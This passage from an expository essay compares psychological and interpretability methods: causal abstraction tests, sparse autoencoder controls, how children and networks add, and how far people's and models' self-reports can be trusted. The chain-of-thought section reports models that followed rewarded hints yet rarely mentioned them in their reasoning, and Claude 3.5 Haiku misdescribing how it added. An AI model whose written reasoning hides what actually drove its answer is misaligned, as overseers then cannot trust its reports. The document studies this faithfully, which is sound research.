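The researcher has to choose the source carefully. With (4, 1, 9) as the source, a + b would again be 5, so the hypothesis would predict 9, the same answer as if the swap had no effect.

Even with a good source, the swap can't rule out one rival explanation, which is that the activations hold a and b separately and a later layer adds all three numbers. The swap would still give 11 in that case. To test for this, the researcher could look for a smaller group of activations that carries only a, so that swapping it gives 13.

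*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With a′ and b′ as the first two numbers of the source, that is

accuracy = (number of swaps with output a′ + b′ + c) / (number of swaps tried)

If 940 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted sum, the accuracy is 94 per cent. How good a score is depends partly on the number of possible answers, since guessing would give about 50 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no task.

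A network can spread S across several activations. Suppose it has two, h₁ = S + 2c and h₂ = S − 2c. For the base input these are 13 and −3, and neither is the running total. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 = S and (h₁ − h₂)/4 = c, so a researcher can convert the activations into S and c, replace S = 5 with S = 7, and convert back. The new activations are 15 and −1, from which the later layers should compute 11. In a real network, researchers don't know the right conversion in advance, so Geiger and colleagues use a training procedure to search for the one whose swaps best match the algorithm's predictions.

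### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to try a very large number of candidate explanations. They trained one network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, to compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

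Researchers ran every possible part of a network by itself and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each gate's value followed correctly from the ones before it. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that might implement each. They accepted only places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy and found 159, with at least one for each algorithm.

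Part of this freedom comes from choosing the threshold above which an activation counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.3 and AND if it is 0.7, and both readings fit all the data. A critic could reply that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and that it only seems to compute two incompatible functions because Méloux and colleagues allowed each variable just two values.

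This is a good reply to that example, but it doesn't explain why 85 different circuits work. Some of them may include unnecessary parts and would therefore fail the minimality test. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuits, but report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different account.

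The number of explanations rose steeply as Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm could fit went from 8 to 3,700. The numbers fell when they trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, although the decline was not significant beyond four gates. Language models may therefore have fewer competing explanations, since they use the same weights for many different tasks. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

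None of these counts applies directly to a language model, but they show that a perfect test result for one explanation is not evidence that all others would fail.

### When the mapping does the work

Converting the two activations into S and c took only addition, subtraction and division, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing such mappings makes the test uninformative, because under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for swaps of values that real inputs produce.

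One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. The activations at any layer are then enough to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the correct values of the algorithm's variables from them, and after a swap it can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, whether or not the network does. Anderson's critics made much the same objection to his mimicry argument when they said that the description theory took its predictions from the picture theory.

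Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such mappings in practice. They tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task on models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm's one internal variable records which of the two names is repeated. Using small neural networks as mappings, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

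An obvious remedy is to allow only *linear* mappings, like the one in the addition example, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This suggests the mappings measured something the model had learned. But researchers have evidence that networks store some information in ways linear mappings can't capture, so a researcher who allows only linear mappings might reject a correct explanation.

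Another remedy is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. I find this remedy more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to already know how a network stores information. But the new inputs have to be different enough, since the mappings for random models also worked on new sentences as long as the names had appeared in training.

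Researchers could also prefer the simplest mapping that works. As the 410-million-weight model learned the task, simpler and simpler mappings became good enough, so the complexity a mapping needs is informative. But nobody has a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, for example to choose between a linear mapping that scores 90 per cent and a more complicated one that scores 98.

### Random networks as a control

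A random network is a useful control for other methods too. If a method finds equally impressive structure in a trained network and a random one, that structure is poor evidence of what the trained network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to find features. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and randomised versions of each.

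They sampled 100 features from every autoencoder and had another language model describe what each feature responded to. To score a description, they showed a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked which markings showed where the feature was active. Features from trained and random networks scored about the same in the larger models, but differed more clearly in the smallest. In a further control, every token received a new list of random numbers each time it appeared, and the scores dropped to about chance.

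Even an untrained network can have features that people can describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because random layers preserve, or even strengthen, structure already present in the text. For example, a given word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "clean" even though the network has learned nothing about cleaning.

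A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over four has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as it should if later features are more abstract. In random models, features tended to stay tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that they have.

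In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction could turn no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. Its features scored 0.88 for how well descriptions predicted their activity, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This version also did as well as the ordinary one on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

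This comparison is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds, because 37 degrees leaves plenty of room for learning. An autoencoder whose directions were fixed at random reproduced only 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary one, and scored about 0.6 on editing instead of about 0.73. Learning the directions clearly helps, but 0.6 is still high enough that a researcher who reported it without the comparison might mistake it for a success.

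Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check the output against the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common, which is a particular worry for anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

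They present this as a criticism of the measurements rather than of autoencoders, and the remedy takes little work. A researcher can run the same test on a random version and report how much better the real one does. This rules out one easy mistake, but it doesn't prove that the features are the ones the network uses.

### Choosing among descriptions

Psychologists could not tell a serial memory search from some parallel ones because they predicted the same reaction times. If a neural network searched a list, a researcher could look at which comparisons it had completed at each layer and interfere with them one at a time. These experiments would distinguish between many explanations that psychologists can't separate. Some disagreements remain even with complete data, as with the neuron that computes OR or AND depending on where the researcher sets the threshold.

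Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether there must be a single correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers are trying to recover. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for one true way of dividing up a network. Biologists can explain a nerve cell's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or by the channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, and neither account replaces the other. Similarly, an account of a network in terms of attention heads need not conflict with one in terms of neurons.

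This is plausible for descriptions at different levels of detail. It helps less with the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the kind of description they wanted and still found different algorithms that passed the same test. If the network computes OR first according to one explanation and something else first according to another, both explanations may be useful, but a researcher predicting what the network will do on an untested input still has to choose between them whenever their predictions differ.

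Williams and colleagues also think that interpretability researchers should use behaviour more, because unusual errors and the way performance breaks down can be evidence against an algorithm that otherwise fits. The XOR network offers little scope for this because it has only four inputs, apart from small variations. A language model has practically unlimited inputs, so even if two explanations give the same predictions for every input tried so far, researchers may still find one for which the predictions differ.

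## Addition explained from behaviour and from the inside

Addition is one of the few capacities that psychologists and interpretability researchers have both studied in detail. Psychologists have measured how long children take to add since the 1960s, and in the 2020s interpretability researchers began tracing how neural networks add.

### Counting up from the larger number

A six-year-old who hasn't memorised 2 + 5 can still work it out by counting. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, compared five ways of doing this. In each, the child starts a mental counter at some number and moves it up one step at a time, so the time to answer is

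t = a + bx

Here x is the number of steps, b is the time each step takes, and a covers everything else.

| Method | Steps for 2 + 5 | Steps for 5 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 and count both numbers | 7 | 7 |
| Start at the first number and count on the second | 5 | 2 |
| Start at the second number and count on the first | 2 | 5 |
| Start at the smaller number and count on the larger | 5 | 5 |
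| Start at the larger number and count on the smaller | 2 | 2 |

Psychologists call the last method the *min strategy*, because the number of steps equals the smaller, or minimum, of the two numbers.

Groen gave 37 first-graders in California the 55 sums of two one-digit numbers that total 9 or less. The children answered by pressing buttons and did the whole set on each of five days, the first for practice. He averaged each child's response times for each sum, leaving out wrong answers and any that took 10 seconds or more.

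The min strategy fitted the times of 20 children. One other child's times best fitted counting both numbers from 0, and none of the five methods fitted the remaining 16. For the 20 children together, the min strategy accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in average time between sums. These children were faster than predicted on doubles such as 3 + 3, so Groen supposed that they had memorised those answers and set x to 0 for them. The fit rose to 76 per cent, and the formula became

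t = 2.51 + 0.41x seconds

It predicts 3.33 seconds for 2 + 5, the same for 5 + 2, and 3.74 for 3 + 6.

Groen and John Parkman published the min model in 1972 in a paper that became a standard reference. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, give its figure for children as 410 milliseconds per step, the same as in the dissertation.

The 76 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from averages over children whom Groen had picked out for fitting the model. For those children individually, the model without the adjustment for doubles accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation. The model also covers only correct answers, but we could extend it by supposing that children sometimes lose count. Most wrong answers should then be out by one, and errors should be more common when the smaller number is larger.

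### How averaging hid the children's methods

Groen chose not to ask the children how they had added, because he thought that young children's reports could be totally misleading and that careful questioning might change the method they used. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes an experiment from the previous year in which Robert Siegler timed young children's sums and also asked the children how they had solved them.

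When he averaged all the trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children reported using the min strategy on only 36 per cent of trials. They reported five methods altogether, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three.

Siegler then sorted the trials by the method children reported. The min model accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in times on trials where they reported the min strategy, and for less than 40 per cent on trials where they reported any other method. This is good evidence that the reports were mostly right, since methods invented afterwards would have been unlikely to match the timings.

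Siegler found that children chose different methods for different sums, which may help explain why the average times fit the min strategy even though children used it on about a third of trials. They mostly remembered answers when both numbers were small, and mostly counted from one when both were large. They used the min strategy more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where counting from one was more common. A slow method was therefore more common on some sums whose smaller number was larger, and this can raise the average time for those sums even if nobody counts on from the larger number.

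In this invented example, nobody uses the min strategy. Remembering an answer always takes 2 seconds, and counting from 1 to 9 always takes 6 seconds.

| Sum | Trials counted from one | Trials remembered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 1 | 10% | 90% | 2.4 s |
| 7 + 2 | 20% | 80% | 2.8 s |
| 6 + 3 | 30% | 70% | 3.2 s |
| 5 + 4 | 40% | 60% | 3.6 s |

The average rises by 0.4 seconds each time the smaller number goes up by one, almost exactly as in the min model. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that children take 0.4 seconds for each step of counting on.

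Analysing each child separately doesn't solve the problem, because the same child switches between methods. Newell's advice never to average over methods therefore applies to one person's times as well as to a group's. In the invented example, a researcher could have spotted the mistake without asking anyone, because every individual time would be either 2 or 6 seconds, with none near the averages. Real times vary more, so the clusters would be harder to see.

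Researchers can also choose sums for which one method is much easier. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave seven sums a day to four- and five-year-olds who had shown no sign of knowing the min strategy. Later they introduced sums such as 24 + 3, which take a long time to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, use of the min strategy rose from 15 to 65 per cent of the trials on which children counted. Some children didn't notice they had changed method, and said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

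The same problem arises with adults. Groen and Parkman found that adults' times rose by only 20 milliseconds per step, which seemed too fast for counting. They suggested that adults remember nearly all the answers but count on about 5 per cent of trials. If adults counted at the children's speed of 410 milliseconds per step on those trials, the average rise would be 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds.

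Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that adults recall the answers to even the smallest sums from memory. They analysed how long 91 adults took to add numbers from 1 to 4, and found that the time rose steadily with the size of both numbers. They think adults run very quickly through an ordered sequence of numbers. Others attribute the rise to memory, since people may recall larger sums more slowly because those sums appear less often in school textbooks. Forty years of timing experiments had not settled which explanation is right.

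### Adding angles

Interpretability researchers began with small networks and *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. After training on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, it answered almost all the others correctly.

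They found that the network treated numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. A network can add the angles by multiplying and subtracting waves:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer, 3, scores cos 0° = 1, but 4 scores cos 30° = 0.87, which is nearly as high. A second circle, on which each hour moves 150 degrees, separates them. There 3 scores 1 again and 4 scores −0.87, so the combined score is 2 for the answer 3 and 0 for the answer 4. Nanda's network used several such circles.

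Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations, and tested the explanation by removing some of the frequencies. The network failed when they removed the few frequencies in the explanation, but not when they removed the others. Because there are only 12,769 possible pairs, they could check the explanation against the whole task, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

### The Clock and the Pizza

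Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same task can add in different ways. They called the method of adding angles the Clock and found a second method, the Pizza, in networks of a slightly different design.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. This midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees for 8 and 7, and 45 degrees for 1 and 2. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same straight line through its centre. Other pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on that line too, and each possible answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

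This is hard when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. If the numbers are d degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint is cos(d/2) from the centre, which is 0.97 for 8 and 7 but only 0.26 for 8 and 3. The networks used several circles, so that numbers far apart on one could be closer together on another.

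Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and those with fixed, equal attention weights tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that mixed the two.

Both methods can give the right answer every time, but their output scores should differ. In a Pizza network, the right answer's lead over the others should shrink when the two numbers are far apart on the circles, whereas in a Clock network it should depend much less on their distance. Zhong and colleagues used this difference as one of their tests, which someone could run by looking only at a network's output scores.

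In *Uncovering a universal abstract algorithm for modular addition in neural networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since argued that such networks all follow the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives conditions under which a set of remainders identifies a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In their account, each group of neurons supplies something like an approximate remainder, and the network combines these.

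If they are right, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. That plan may be enough to explain why so many different networks can learn the task, but to predict which pairs will be hardest for a particular network, we still need to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

### Heuristics and helices in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that several open models used for arithmetic. They found that roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic.

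Many of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the score of every answer between 90 and 100, while another raises the score of every answer ending in 5. The correct answer, 95, gets the highest score because many neurons raise it, though no single neuron needs to compute the sum. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum, the answer suffered more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons.

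On this account, a model should fail when too few rules support the right answer, and its wrong answer should usually satisfy several of the same rules. For 36 + 59, the wrong answers 85 and 94 should therefore be more likely than 12.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* suggests that language models have no general method of adding. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue instead that three models use a version of the Clock. In their account, the models represent each number as a point on a *helix*, a shape like a coiled spring. The point's position along the spring gives the number's size, and its positions around four circles give the number's remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

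They traced the calculation in most detail in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Layers 14 to 18 combined the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turned that helix into the answer. At some layers, a helix for the sum, which used 9 dimensions, described the activations better than a standard statistical summary that used 27.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this "compelling evidence" for the Clock, because the Clock's central step produces the sum's helix. It is good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence about how they compute it, since the Pizza or a collection of rules of thumb could also produce that helix.

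### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, with two main paths. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums roughly in the low nineties. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths determine the answer, 95, if the first narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one of those ends in 5.

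When Anthropic asked Haiku how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no carried 1 passing from the units to the tens. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add because training rewarded correct answers. Training did not require the description to match the method.

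Haiku may also have taken the question as a request for a method. People who ask how to get 95 usually want one they can follow, and the schoolbook method is a good answer for them. But it misdescribes what Haiku did, just as a child misdescribes what she did when she says she counted from one after counting aloud from the larger number.

People don't all use the schoolbook method either. *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* (Lemaire and Brun) found that third- and fifth-graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34 + 68. Someone adding 36 and 59 might add 60 to 36 and then take away 1.

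The graph is strong evidence that the two paths contributed to the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing else did, because attribution graphs leave out part of the calculation. A graph of one prompt also can't show how often Haiku adds this way. However, to check what the features respond to, Anthropic plotted their activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

### Whether the accounts conflict

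These studies examined different models, so they could all be right, and their explanations overlap. On the helix's circle of 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If 95 scores 1 for the sum 36 + 59, then 94 and 96 score cos 3.6° = 0.998, so this circle mainly gives the rough size of the answer. The circle of 10 gives the last digit. Haiku's two paths provide the same two pieces of information. A rule-of-thumb neuron for answers in the nineties could use the first circle, and one for answers ending in 5 could use the second.

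The two accounts differ mainly in how a network gets from two numbers to their sum. In the Clock, adding 6 and 9 uses the same operation as adding 2 and 4, with different angles. Haiku seems to have something closer to a table, with separate features for particular pairs of last digits. Researchers could test which method a model uses by disabling whatever it uses to add 6 and 9. This should mainly reduce accuracy on sums with those last digits if the model uses a table, but on many other sums as well if it adds angles.

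More recent work has not yet joined these accounts. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that interchange interventions on one of the numbers in a sum made the original answer less likely when performed in the early and middle layers. This helps locate where models use the numbers, but a model would have to use them at that stage whether it relied on a table, a helix or a bag of heuristics. The paper says that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models "remains open".

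### What the answers alone could have shown

A psychologist would have learned little from timing Haiku's addition but could have learned something from its errors. The table compares some likely mistakes on a sum that needs a carry and on one that doesn't.

| What goes wrong | 36 + 59 = 95 | 32 + 57 = 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method, forgetting to carry | 85 | No error |
| Two paths, with the rough size wrong | 85 or 105 | 79 or 99 |
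| Two paths, with the last digit wrong | 94 or 96, for example | 88 or 90, for example |

An answer of 85 to 36 + 59 fits either method. If a model also made errors of 10 in both directions on sums without a carry, forgetting to carry could not explain them. Errors confined to particular pairs of last digits would suggest a table. A capable model may make too few errors on two-digit sums to show any pattern. But some developers let users see the probabilities of other possible answers, and the most probable of these could be as useful as actual mistakes.

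These tests wouldn't show whether a rough size comes from a helix or from separate neurons, and somebody has to think of the two-path method before they can design them. Anthropic got that idea from the graph. Behavioural tests can then check it on thousands of sums, including many for which nobody has drawn a graph.

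## What people and models say about their own reasons

A *self-report* is a person's or model's account of its own states, reasons or methods. It is a third source of explanations, alongside behaviour and internals, and by far the easiest to obtain, but it is hard to know when to believe it. The children Siegler studied mostly described their methods correctly, which he could tell because their reports fitted their response times. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the wrong method for adding 36 and 59, as Anthropic found by tracing the sum inside the network.

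### Reasons people give afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to influence a later task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Right after the task, the experimenters asked the students why they had given each answer.

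All eight cues worked. On average, they doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them.

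Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students knew. For each target word they calculated an "awareness ratio":

students who reported an influence / (cued students who gave the target − uncued students who gave it)

In an invented example, 8 of 40 cued students say "Tide", as do 4 of 40 students who never saw the cue. The cue accounts for about four of the cued students' answers. If six cued students say it influenced them, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 150 per cent. The real ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent.

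The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a real influence, but it can't show which of them were wrong. If 10 per cent would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of the cued students who said it didn't need the cue, and "my mother uses it" may be the right explanation for them.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a response, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file in which they had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate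 about ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but the women's reports bore little relation to what had affected their liking for her.

Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis found signs that the women had some access to their reasons. The experiment still supplies a useful standard, which is that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 doesn't meet this standard, because anyone could have guessed it without knowing anything about Haiku.

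In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

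People noticed the swap at the time on about 13 per cent of these trials, or no more than 26 per cent if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact turned down, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. Someone who says he chose a woman for her earrings must be wrong about his reason if the woman he chose wore none. This experiment can therefore identify individual errors, which the word-pair experiment could not.

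People's explanations of their real choices were about as detailed, emotional and confident as their invented ones, so a listener would have had trouble telling them apart. This doesn't show that the explanations of real choices are also invented.

### Reports made during a task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying can say "carry the 1" because they are attending to that step. Someone who answers questions later has to remember what they were thinking, and may have forgotten. If the question concerns something they never attended to, they can only infer an answer. The students presumably never noticed a connection between "ocean–moon"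 and "Tide", so they had no memory of it to report.

Ericsson and Simon wanted psychologists to treat people's reports as data, like response times, and to explain how people produce them rather than simply trust them. Someone who says they solved a problem by using subgoals might not remember any. If they name a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence about how they reached the solution, the report is much harder to explain unless they remembered it.

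The two sides are closer than they appear. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies did not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people interrupted in the middle of a process. Ericsson and Simon's account explains why Siegler's children reported fairly accurately, since a child who is counting has to attend to the count. But an accurate think-aloud report can still leave out an influence that the speaker never noticed.

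### Questionnaires

A personality questionnaire asks respondents to describe themselves in general rather than recall a particular occasion. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models questionnaires about self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. They then measured the models' behaviour with tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would lose it points. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to agree with the user.

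About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82 per cent of links ran in the human direction.

These figures show that most of the traits models report do not correlate with their behaviour as people's do. They are weaker evidence that the models' answers were false, because a model could truthfully describe itself as kind and cooperative and still not give way to a user's opinion. A more direct test would be to ask the model how often it gives way and then count how often it does.

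Han and colleagues have better evidence from prompts that assigned the models a personality. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in. Anyone relying on the questionnaire would have greatly overestimated the prompt's effect.

### Written reasoning and hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text resembles thinking aloud, and it also affects the answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought mentions a known influence on the model's answer.

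"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged using the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

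A researcher can run the same model on the same question with the hint removed, but Nisbett and Wilson couldn't ask the same student to name a detergent again as if the student had never learned "ocean–moon". Some of a model's answers change from run to run by chance, and Chen and colleagues adjusted their figures for this. Reasoning that left out the hints was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting them to save space.

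In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six versions of the task they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Reasoning that omits a hint can still contain true steps, and the steps may have contributed to the answer. But someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

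### Planting a thought

Researchers need other evidence of the state a self-report describes to check whether the report is accurate. Johansson and colleagues knew which face each person had chosen, but not what had gone on in the person's mind. Siegler had response times, which are indirect evidence. In a neural network, researchers can set an internal state and see whether the model's report changes to match.

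Lindsey (2026) used this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether models can introspect. He required a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The state also has to affect the report from inside the network, so a model that infers its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify. The model must also register the state in some way before putting it into words. If a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" merely because that word has become likely, without first registering the state.

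Lindsey therefore told models that he might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they detected one. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations a(dust) after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

v = a(dust) − average of a(other words)

He then added v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly.

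With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. When the strength was too low, the model usually reported nothing, and at too high a strength, the concept took over its answer. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model said it did not detect a thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

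An injection might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey tried the same injections with unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The injections did not make it answer yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because doing so let it mention the word. Lindsey tested this by inviting it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still reported a detection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

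These results make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model says yes in 20 per cent of those and never otherwise. After a "no", the probability that there was an injection is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

which is only slightly below the original 0.5. Lindsey also warns that models may invent further details, such as how a thought feels.

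Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test on large open models and found that the models could often detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify what had been injected. When the models guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things. Macar and Yang also found modest detection rates and no false alarms in open models, but the ability was absent before post-training, the stage when developers train a model to behave as an assistant.

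Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", as though it had been Opus 4.1's answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" pattern into its activations from before the answer, the model said it had meant to say the word. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's claim about its intention must have depended partly on its earlier activations. Researchers can't make the equivalent change to a person's memory in a choice-blindness study.

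### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal states are available for it to report. They built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what words a pattern of activations tends to make a model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated

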